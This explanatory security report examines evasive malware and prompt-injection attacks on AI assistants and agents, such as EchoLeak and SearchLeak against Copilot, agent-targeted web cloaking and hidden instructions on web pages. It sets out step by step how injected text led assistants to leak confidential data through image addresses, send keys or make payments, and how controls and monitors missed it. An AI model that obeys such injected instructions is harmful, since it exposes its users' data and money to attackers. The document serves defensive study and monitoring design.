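By this definition, a program that behaves the same way on every machine can't hide, because a detector can run it and compare its behaviour with that of known programs, however thoroughly its author scrambles the code. The proof assumes that a reasonable number of test runs can distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones, which isn't always true of real software. To escape such a detector, malware has to behave harmlessly on most machines and still recognise its target. The paper finds that schemes that are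 hard to undo "necessarily rely on a construct based on environmental keying".

"Necessarily" is a little too strong, since the paper examines known techniques and doesn't rule out every alternative. By the same argument, keying is of little use for mass attacks, because if a condition holds on many computers, an analyst has a good chance of finding one where the payload opens. Ordinary ransomware makes money by infecting many victims, and a condition narrow enough to resist a search would exclude most of them.

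A monitor that flagged programs simply for containing encrypted code would make many mistakes. Software companies also encrypt code, for example to protect it from copying. Asghar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise obfuscation by encryption and ran it on 200,000 malicious and 200,000 benign programs. It flagged 10.9% of the malicious ones and 6.5% of the benign ones. At those rates, scanning 10,000 programs, ten of them malicious, would produce about one correct alarm and 650 false ones. These figures cover every kind of obfuscation by encryption, and the paper doesn't estimate how common environmental keying is.

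### What a sensor on the target could record

Environmental keying stops protecting the payload once it runs on its target. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge that someone with access to both the program and the environment that activates it can learn all its secrets. The payload must be decrypted to run, and it must do something to be useful to the attacker. An endpoint sensor on the right machine could therefore record files, processes and connections that researchers have not seen in any laboratory run of Gauss. Like any live monitor, though, it could record this activity only after the payload had started running.

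The module does little that a monitor could notice before the payload activates. A computer with 20 Path folders and one suitable program name gives it 441 ordered pairs to test. Steube's program ran over 30 times faster on the graphics card than on an ordinary processor of the time, which suggests the processor could test about 16,000 guesses a second. At that rate, the whole check would take about 0.03 seconds. Ordinary software also reads the Path setting and lists installed programs, so an alarm on those actions would go off constantly.

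The sensor's record also has to reach an investigator. Asghar and colleagues, citing an earlier report, say the intended victim was on a network with no internet connection. A sensor that relied on sending data to its vendor could not deliver its record from there. Examining the machine later may not be enough either. Riordan and Schneier note that a program can discard its trigger condition after activation, so the investigator might find the payload but not what triggered it.

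An organisation that suspects it is the target can test the module against its own computers' settings, which Kaspersky could not do. The strings and stored values that Kaspersky published are enough for this test, which is as quick as the module's own check. If a pair matched, the organisation could decrypt the payload in a laboratory without waiting for an attack.

A defender can remove the program that carries the payload without understanding the payload itself. Many antivirus products already detected one Gauss module before Kaspersky recognised its connection to Flame, an earlier spying program with similar code. The attackers needed to know the target's configuration before they could choose the key, and according to Asghar and colleagues, another component of Gauss collected this information. A sensor could detect that collection before the payload opened, but not if the attackers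 learned the configuration in some other way.

### A neural network in place of exact names

In 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, a program that hid ransomware inside video-conferencing software. The program could decrypt the ransomware only when a neural network recognised a particular person's face in the camera's picture.

Gauss needs exact names, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. A neural network can give the same answer for different pictures of the same face, so an attacker can target something that never looks exactly the same twice. An analyst can see that Gauss compares folder names, but can't easily tell from the numbers inside a neural network whose face it recognises.

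DeepLocker was a laboratory demonstration, and it loses its advantages once it activates. A sensor could then record a video-conferencing program rewriting the user's documents, which such a program does not normally need to do.

### Malware that calls a language model

Some recent malware omits some of its instructions and gets them from a language model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the earliest known example in use, LAMEHUG, in July 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group had identified another, PROMPTFLUX, a month earlier. It uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, probably to evade scanners that look for known code. The samples were unfinished and could not yet compromise a computer. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a third, HONESTCUE, which gets code from Gemini that downloads more malware and runs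 it in memory without saving it to disk.

An analyst can't tell just from reading these programs what the model will send back. But the model will normally answer any computer with a working account, so the programs aren't environmentally keyed. A sandbox with internet access can therefore record an answer and what the program does with it, although the next answer may differ.

Defenders can observe the request. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. A monitor on a company network can record the connection to the model's provider, but such connections are routine in an office where many people use AI. An endpoint sensor can identify the program that made the connection, and an unknown program that contacts a model is more suspicious than a browser. The provider can read the request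 and close the account that sent it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources it had linked to PROMPTFLUX.

CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that researchers at Cisco Talos described in September 2026, makes several such requests. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), it asks DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini to vote on whether to steal data, inject code into another program or make itself start automatically. It doesn't need commands from an attacker's server, so defenders can't stop it by blocking one. But its requests to four providers form an unusual pattern, and an analyst can find every available action in its code. Talos confirmed the voting procedure from the code but never observed a complete attack, because the sample contained only placeholder account keys.

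Talos also released a tool that searches file records for embedded prompts, providers' addresses and text meant to mislead AI analysts. A match in the lowest tier means only that a file contains AI-related text, as many legitimate programs do. A higher tier requires a combination of traces that suggests the program uses a model.

Attackers can also use language models without building requests to them into the malware. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* summarises findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on systems that coordinate several AI agents to scan targets, find weaknesses and generate attacks. If an attacker runs such a system on their own computers, the requests to the model never cross the victim's network, so a monitor on that network can record only the attack itself.

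## EchoLeak: an email that gave instructions to an enterprise assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee one email, without putting a program on the employee's computer. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, confidential data could be sent to the attacker's server.

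Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published an advisory under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

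The only people known to have carried out EchoLeak are the researchers who reported it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in the sense that it worked on a widely used product. Aim Labs' account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), relays Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain how Microsoft checked.

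### From an outside email to a web request

Copilot relies on retrieval-augmented generation: it searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In EchoLeak, the data took this path:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The message is plain text with no attachment, so an email scanner has no suspicious file to examine.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about a project. Copilot searches the mailbox, files and chats, and the outside email is among the results.
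3. Copilot combines the question, the internal documents and the email in one prompt. The model follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data from the prompt.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
5. The request passes through a Microsoft service to the attacker's server, which records the address and therefore the data.

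The employee might notice what looks like a broken image. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does still have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. That condition was easy to meet, because Copilot retrieved Aim's test email in response to questions on various topics.

According to Ravia, the attacker could obtain only what was in the prompt, which included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker would therefore have obtained more sensitive information if the user had asked about salaries than if they had asked about the canteen.

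### What the controls inspected

Microsoft had placed several controls along this path. The first was a classifier that inspected incoming text for prompt injections before it reached the model. It could inspect the email's text, but not the employee's future question or the documents that would appear beside the email in the prompt. A request to find and summarise information is ordinary in a business email, and becomes theft only if a model carries it out with someone else's data. Ravia considers an email like Aim's inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce.

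A second control inspected the model's answer and removed links to outside websites. It checked how links were written in the text but had no information about what the browser would request when displaying it.

The third control was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images and other material. The browser enforced the policy and allowed the image request because it was addressed to an approved Microsoft service. The browser had no information about where that service would send a request of its own.

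Copilot also normally lists the sources it used, which might have led an attentive employee to the strange email, but Aim could make it omit that email. A record made by the search software is therefore more reliable than a list that depends on the model's answer, because the software can log what it retrieved regardless of what the model writes. Reddy and Gujral classify the missing source as a logging and monitoring failure, and match it with US government security controls on the content, creation and review of audit records.

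Their case study also rates eight possible defences against each stage of the attack. The ratings are judgements based on public information. One sentence refers to "our tests", but the limitations section makes clear that the researchers ran no experiments. In the table, they judge that using only internal sources by default would not stop the automatic leak. But elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim seems right, because the attacker's instructions would then never reach the prompt.

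### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a general condition for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text an outsider may have written, and can send information out.

Copilot had all three. It could read whatever the employee could read, and anyone who knew the employee's email address could put text in front of it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a reviewer who checked its list of tools might have concluded that it could not communicate with outsiders. But the data leaked through an image that the browser loaded. Willison's definition covers this, since he counts an image request, or even a link for the user to click, as external communication. Anyone who applies the test therefore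 has to examine the software that displays the answer as well as the agent's tools.

Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, which leaves the model just as likely to follow an outsider's instructions. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now also removes some links and images from incoming text, and has reportedly given customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Those restrictions can make Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks about a delivery may well need the supplier's email.

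The trifecta is more useful for designing an agent than for monitoring one. Copilot met all three conditions every time it used an outside email to answer a harmless question, so an alarm based on them would go off constantly during normal use. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injected sentence can redirect an invoice payment if the agent reads outside text and has a payment tool, even if no private data leaves the company.

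Aim Labs proposed a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) argues that this is simply prompt injection, and he is right that the mechanism is old. Aim also had a commercial reason to define a new category, since Ravia's report ends by advertising a product that protects against it. Still, the term suggests that a monitor could look for outside sources that affect what happens to internal data. To detect this, the monitor would need a record of where each piece of text came from (its provenance) and some test of whether the outside text influenced the result.

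### What a log would have needed

Three records together could have shown the leak.

| Record | What it would have contained | What it would have left open on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | The outside email and the internal documents, with the origin of each | Whether the model followed the email |
| Generated answer | The image address, as the model wrote it | Whether the browser requested the image, and where the data in the address came from |
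| Outbound request | The full address, the time and the server that finally received it | Which document the data came from, and why it was sent |

Each record would have looked fairly ordinary. Suppose employees ask Copilot 3,000 questions a day, and a third of the answers draw on both internal documents and outside email. An alarm on that mixture alone would go off 1,000 times a day. To connect the three records, an investigator needs a session identifier, a label that all three share. The investigator could then see that an internal document and an outside email entered the same prompt, that text from the document appeared in an image address, and that a server outside the company received a request for that address seconds later. Together, these events would be strong evidence of a leak, though the records wouldn't prove that the model acted because of the email.

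No single observer at the victim's company could have collected all of this. Copilot's search and its model run on Microsoft's servers. A network sensor at the company could have recorded the browser's request, but only as a connection to a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to use. Reddy and Gujral write that the final request could reach the attacker from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's internet address. Ravia's account, in which the Microsoft service makes the request on the browser's behalf, supports the first possibility. In that case, the attacker's address would appear in Microsoft's records but not in the company's. If Microsoft kept those records, it was therefore much better able than its customers to tell whether anyone had used the flaw.

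This mattered during the months between Aim's report and the full fix. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack. A customer would have had to notice it from only a small part of the evidence.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing requests, with privacy protection. The logs need that protection because they contain copies of confidential documents. The data leaves as soon as the browser displays the answer, so a check must run before then to stop the leak. Reddy and Gujral suggest holding each answer until a program has looked for unapproved addresses, strings of random-looking characters, and unusually long responses to short questions. They give no detection or false-positive rates for these checks, and employees often want a long response to a short question.

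### SearchLeak, a year later

Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak when researchers disclosed it. *SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes a separate flaw in the same family of products. The attack targets Copilot Enterprise Search and begins with a link instead of an email. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site and contains the text of a search request. When an employee clicks it, Copilot carries out the request as though the employee had typed it, and searches the employee's mailbox, calendar and files. As in EchoLeak, the stolen data leaves in the address of an image.

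Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the assumption that the victim didn't have to do anything. Varonis' description supports Microsoft's view that a click is needed.

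The log that would have exposed EchoLeak might not have shown the source of this attack, because the outsider's instructions arrived in the place reserved for the user's request, and all the retrieved documents could be the employee's own. An investigator would also need to know whether the employee typed the request or a link supplied it. Unlike EchoLeak, though, this attack gives defenders a chance to find the instructions in the link before Copilot has read any private data. Varonis advises companies to look for Copilot Search links whose text contains web-page code or directions to put data into image addresses. A filter that checks only a link's site would probably let these links through, because the site is Microsoft's.

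Two of the controls failed for familiar reasons. Microsoft's software made the answer safe to display only after the model had finished writing it, but by then the browser had displayed the unfinished answer and sent the request. The content policy again approved a Microsoft service, this time part of Bing, with no information about the address the service would contact next. Varonis recommends that companies review every approved site that fetches addresses supplied by users, which would also have applied to EchoLeak.

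### How often current models follow injected instructions

Both attacks also required the model to follow the injected instructions. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of Aim's report, and developers have since trained newer models to resist such instructions. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the first, which used OpenAI's own automated attacker, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI also trained the model with this kind of attacker, so the result may be weaker evidence of how well the model resists unfamiliar kinds of attack.

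The second test used 1,810 attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The attacks were instructions placed in material that an agent read while it wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. OpenAI reports the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful actions tested. It was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

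Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, so its results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The browser result is impressive, but the headline overstates it. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and real attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

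These results depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports browser tests of Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. In those tests, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds its own agent on a rented model can't assume it will get the lower rate.

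*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject because its business includes assessing the risks of AI products. The company advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates as a strength. PromptArmor starts with long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones its own researchers have found. The attacks try to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. Across the original 21 models, 34.9% of the attacks succeeded.

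| Model | Gray Swan tests, success within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

Claude Opus 5 has a lower rate than GPT-6 Astra in the first column and a higher one in the second. Neither difference shows which model is safer in an office, because the first compares results from two different sets of attacks and the second is within the margin of error. The evidence for a difference between generations is stronger. OpenAI's card and PromptArmor's benchmark both show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and PromptArmor has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. The range from 2.4% to 91.4% also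 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a given email will succeed against a given company. The testers chose attacks they expected to be difficult to resist, so the rates are higher than they would be for crude attacks. But an attacker can easily try many times. Willison raises a similar objection to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a figure he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a product, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

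Repeated attempts aren't independent. TechFeed gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate of 0.5% would imply about 7%, but the measured figure was 5.5%. Successes probably cluster in a few scenarios where the model is weak, while repeated attempts elsewhere achieve little. An average rate could therefore overstate or understate a company's risk, depending on whether its agent's daily work resembles one of the weak scenarios.

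A model can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and the model put data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of them. Instructions to ask the user before certain actions did not help Astra (4.5%), but they reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary work should produce fewer. Still, when a monitor detects confidential data leaving through an agent, that alone doesn't show that someone injected an instruction.

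## Web pages that show AI agents different text

The EchoLeak email contained the same text for everyone, so an investigator who found it could read what the assistant had read. A website, however, can send different content to each visitor. Phishing sites have long used this practice, called cloaking, to show a harmless page to security companies and a fraudulent one to victims. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, August 2025), a paper from the software company JFrog, applied cloaking to AI agents.

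Zychlinski built a small internal website that showed people ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an AI agent, it instead sent a page that required the agent to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tested the site with Cursor, a coding program in which a language model can read files and run commands. The attack succeeded with all three models he used: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A site like this can send the real documentation afterwards, so the user gets the expected answer and has no reason to suspect an attack.

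The test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of runs. If he ran each model once, three successes in three attempts are consistent with an average success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. He also didn't measure how often the server misclassified people as agents, or test whether the models would have followed the instructions as often if everyone had received the same page. He plausibly claims that ordinary security crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically to inspect them) would miss the instructions, but he didn't run one against the site. The three models are over a year old, and newer ones resist injected instructions more often.

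### The condition is on the attacker's server

Malware that looks for an analysis sandbox contains the code for its checks, so an analyst can study them. A cloaked website runs the equivalent check on the attacker's server. An investigator normally has only the pages that the server sent, not the code that chose them, and so can't force that code to take a different branch.

Analysts can still guess the condition by visiting the page repeatedly under different identities, but this is much harder than guessing the key to Gauss. They could test guesses about Gauss on their own computers without the attackers finding out, whereas every guess on a website is a request that the attacker can log. The attacker can also change the condition after the first suspicious visit, or send the instructions only once. An investigator might eventually get the code by seizing the server or persuading the hosting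 company to cooperate, but too late to protect the first victim.

A monitor at the targeted agent's model input still receives the page's instructions before the agent acts on them, because they must reach the model in a form it can read.

### Reprompt: instructions that arrive in later replies

An attacker can also keep most of the instructions on a server until the attack is under way. Varonis' *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot carried out a prompt contained in the link, as in SearchLeak, which Varonis found later. The prompt directed Copilot to contact the attacker's server and follow whatever instructions came back.

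The attacker could base each reply on what Copilot had already revealed. For example, if an early answer revealed the victim's profession, the attacker could ask for more sensitive details about their work. In Varonis' demonstration, the attacker used successive replies to request the user's location, other information about the user and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the chat.

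Varonis is right that nobody could tell from the first prompt what data would leave, but the prompt was still suspicious because it made Copilot take further instructions from an outside address. A monitor could have raised an alarm on that alone. To find out what the attacker took, an investigator would have needed the later replies from that address and Copilot's requests to it. These probably passed between Microsoft's servers and the attacker's, since closing the chat didn't stop them, so a sensor on the victim's computer would have missed them.

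Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but it applied only to the first request. Varonis recommends that vendors apply such checks to every later step too. The flaw did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time Varonis published its report.

### Instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest published count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The table shows the instructions' purposes. Some instructions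 had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors by getting them to respond in a telltale way | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
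| Steal secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Much of this comes from website owners trying to keep AI systems away from their material, and theft is very rare. But the researchers point out that their method can miss instructions that are disguised or in other languages. It would also miss a page like Zychlinski's, because a site can send Common Crawl's crawler the harmless version, so the study can't show how common agent-specific pages are.

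*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes more malicious examples. In December 2025, the team reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. One page contained 24 attempts, some of which appeared only after a delay, so a scanner that checked the page immediately would have missed those. Unit 42 describes twelve other cases, including attempts to make agents delete databases, buy running shoes and send $5,000 through PayPal. It classified 14.2% of the attacks it observed as attempts to destroy data, while Khodayari and colleagues found attempts to make agents run harmful commands in only about 1% of the instructions they studied. These percentages are hard to compare because the categories differ and a security company's records are not a random sample of the web.

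Google also searched Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). It is hard to know how much this increase matters without the starting number. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, whose findings the article also covers, saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one of Forcepoint's ten examples as a PayPal payment of exactly $5,000. This may well be the example Unit 42 had reported the month before, so adding the companies' examples together could count it twice.

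*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents by August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol together rose by 67% on 16 criminal forums that the security company Bitsight followed from February to August. This shows growing interest, but forum posts about agents don't necessarily involve injection. The tool the Help Net Security article describes in most detail scans targets for weaknesses, using stolen API keys billed to their owners.

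### Which agents obeyed

All these counts cover published text, and there is much less evidence that agents followed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which hidden text got an advertisement past an AI reviewer in actual use.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found. They gave 13 models the pages in four formats and asked for summaries, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The models had no tools, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer doesn't prove that the agent resisted the injection.

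In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) tested whether real visitors to his website would follow hidden instructions. From 12 to 23 April 2026, pages on the site contained one of three invisible texts, chosen at random. Each text told agents to visit a particular address and supply their name and a code that identified the text. Of 48 outside requests, 11 contained the code, and none contained both the code and a name.

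Monperrus counts the 11 as partial confirmations, but they are weak evidence that a model followed the instruction. A crawler that collects every address on a page could have sent the code without interpreting the instruction. OpenAI's crawler, for example, left the name blank or returned the unfilled placeholder, as a simple link collector would. The experiment ended early because an outsider reported the hidden text to the hosting company.

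In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a website that offered a fake programming library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool in a sandbox, and four of them paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site requested, so those payments may have been unrelated to the site or to agents.

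The best evidence from real companies comes from agents that followed ordinary documentation. Some websites now publish a separate file, called llms.txt, to help AI agents use the site. Researchers checked 6,214 domains and found 120 such files that referred to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and put harmless test packages there. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that a package installed at a Fortune 500 company contacted them within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents installed outside code because a web page mentioned it, even though nobody had planted an instruction for them. An attacker who registered the same names could have supplied malware.

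*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, divides attacks of this kind into six categories by what they target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the interaction of several agents, or the person supervising them. Hidden web text belongs mainly in the perception category. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that every category has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper is useful as a list of things to test, but a proof of concept, like Zychlinski's, doesn't show that criminals are using the method.

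### Storing what the agent received

An investigator who opens a suspicious page the next day may see different content. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about 34% of the instructions they had found in the visible or hidden parts of the page body were gone. The site owners might have removed them, or the sites might have sent different content to an automated browser. The researchers checked the pages again by hand in an ordinary browser, but that can't show what a server would have sent to another visitor.

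The safest solution is to save each page when the agent reads it, along with the address, the time and the identity the agent presented. Storage needn't be expensive. The 1.2 billion pages in the Common Crawl sample took up about 200 tebibytes uncompressed, or roughly 180 kilobytes each, so a company whose agents read 10,000 pages of that size a day would store about 1.8 gigabytes daily, not counting images. Protecting the archive may cost more than storing it, because agents also read confidential pages.

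An investigator needs both the text the model read, to know what could have influenced it, and the server's original reply, to see whether anyone had hidden that text from people. Many agents convert a page to plain text before the model reads it, which removes the evidence that some of the text was invisible. That may be why models in the summarisation tests followed instructions most often in plain text (3.9% of runs) and less often in the original page code (1.1%), although the comparison is not entirely fair because the page code was so long that 20.3% of those runs failed. If a script added the instructions after the page loaded, they may be missing from both the original reply and a later copy, so the agent's browser also has to save the finished page.

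Storing a page doesn't by itself stop an attack. A detector could examine the text before the model reads it, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* shows that a simple keyword search is unreliable. The researchers rejected 57% of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Unit 42's article begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands the article quotes.

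### Fetching the page again

A monitor can look for cloaking by requesting the same page under another identity and comparing the two copies, much as an analyst might run a program in several sandboxes. Zychlinski recommends crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor, and decoy agents that raise an alarm when a website tries to obtain secrets from them. The comparison works only if the server accepts the second identity as real and the attacker isn't targeting only one company's agents. It also can't detect static instructions, which are sent to every visitor and so appear in both copies. These make up most of what researchers have found so far.

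Legitimate pages also differ between visits. Prices and advertisements may change, and many sites adapt to the visitor's language or location. Some differences are meant for agents. A site might reasonably send them a shorter page without menus, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines how GitHub projects use hidden text to coordinate their own agents.

A single comparison can mislead. Monperrus' website chose among three texts at random, so any two visits had a two-thirds chance of receiving different ones, whoever the visitors were. A monitor could reduce this problem by making several visits under each identity and raising an alarm only if each identity always received the same text but the two identities' texts differed. With two visits per identity, random choice among three texts would produce this pattern 7.4% of the time, and with three visits each, 0.8%. But the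 extra requests give the attacker more opportunities to notice the test, and they can do harm if visiting the address triggers an action, such as confirming an order.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good comparison. If agents read 10,000 pages a day and found instructions at the same rate as Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, they would encounter a page containing them about every twelve days. A comparison that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms over the same period. The real ratio could be quite different, because agents don't visit random pages and nobody knows how common cloaked pages are. Still, comparing pages only after some other warning makes more sense than fetching every page twice. The monitor could also ignore changes in prices and dates and look only for instructions that appear in one copy.

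### Checking only what the agent does

A monitor at the tool gateway could block this kind of attack without inspecting the page's contents. In Zychlinski's test, the agent read a secret key and sent it to a website it had just visited. A rule against sending stored keys to unapproved sites would have stopped this, whether or not the site was cloaked. The rule would occasionally block legitimate work, because some real developer services also require keys, but a person could approve each of those sites once.

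A rule has to suit the attack it is meant to stop. Zscaler suspects that the attackers chose payments of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit on the amount would let those payments through, but a list of approved recipients would stop them. Installing packages is a normal part of a coding agent's work, so a useful rule for the agents that installed the researchers' test packages would have to check where a package came from and who had registered it.

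Some attacks don't lead to any unusual action. If hidden text makes an agent recommend a particular spa, as on one page that Unit 42 found, the agent is still writing a recommendation, as its user requested. Approving a scam advertisement is also a routine action for an AI ad reviewer. The tool gateway would record an ordinary approval, and an investigator would need the stored page to find the hidden instruction to approve the ad.

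## SANDWORM_MODE: a worm that checks its surroundings and instructs coding assistants

SANDWORM_MODE was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It reached developers through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It checked what kind of machine it was on to determine when to act, and it hid instructions where AI coding assistants would read them. The security company Socket disclosed it on 20 February 2026, according to Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026).

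At least 19 packages carried the worm, many with names a developer might type by mistake, such as a misspelling of "Claude Code". Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they still worked like the packages they imitated, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect them.

Researchers also found four related packages that contained nothing malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026). A scanner would be right to pass these, but their owner could later publish a harmful version under the same name, so a clean result applies only to the version examined.

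### Why it waited on laptops and hurried on build servers

The worm has two stages. The first starts when a program loads the package. Within seconds, it collects cryptocurrency keys and the tokens that let a developer publish packages or change code on GitHub, and it immediately sends the cryptocurrency keys to the attacker. On a developer's own computer, it then waits 48 hours, plus up to 48 more depending on the machine, before decrypting the second stage, which searches password managers, spreads the worm and interferes with coding assistants.

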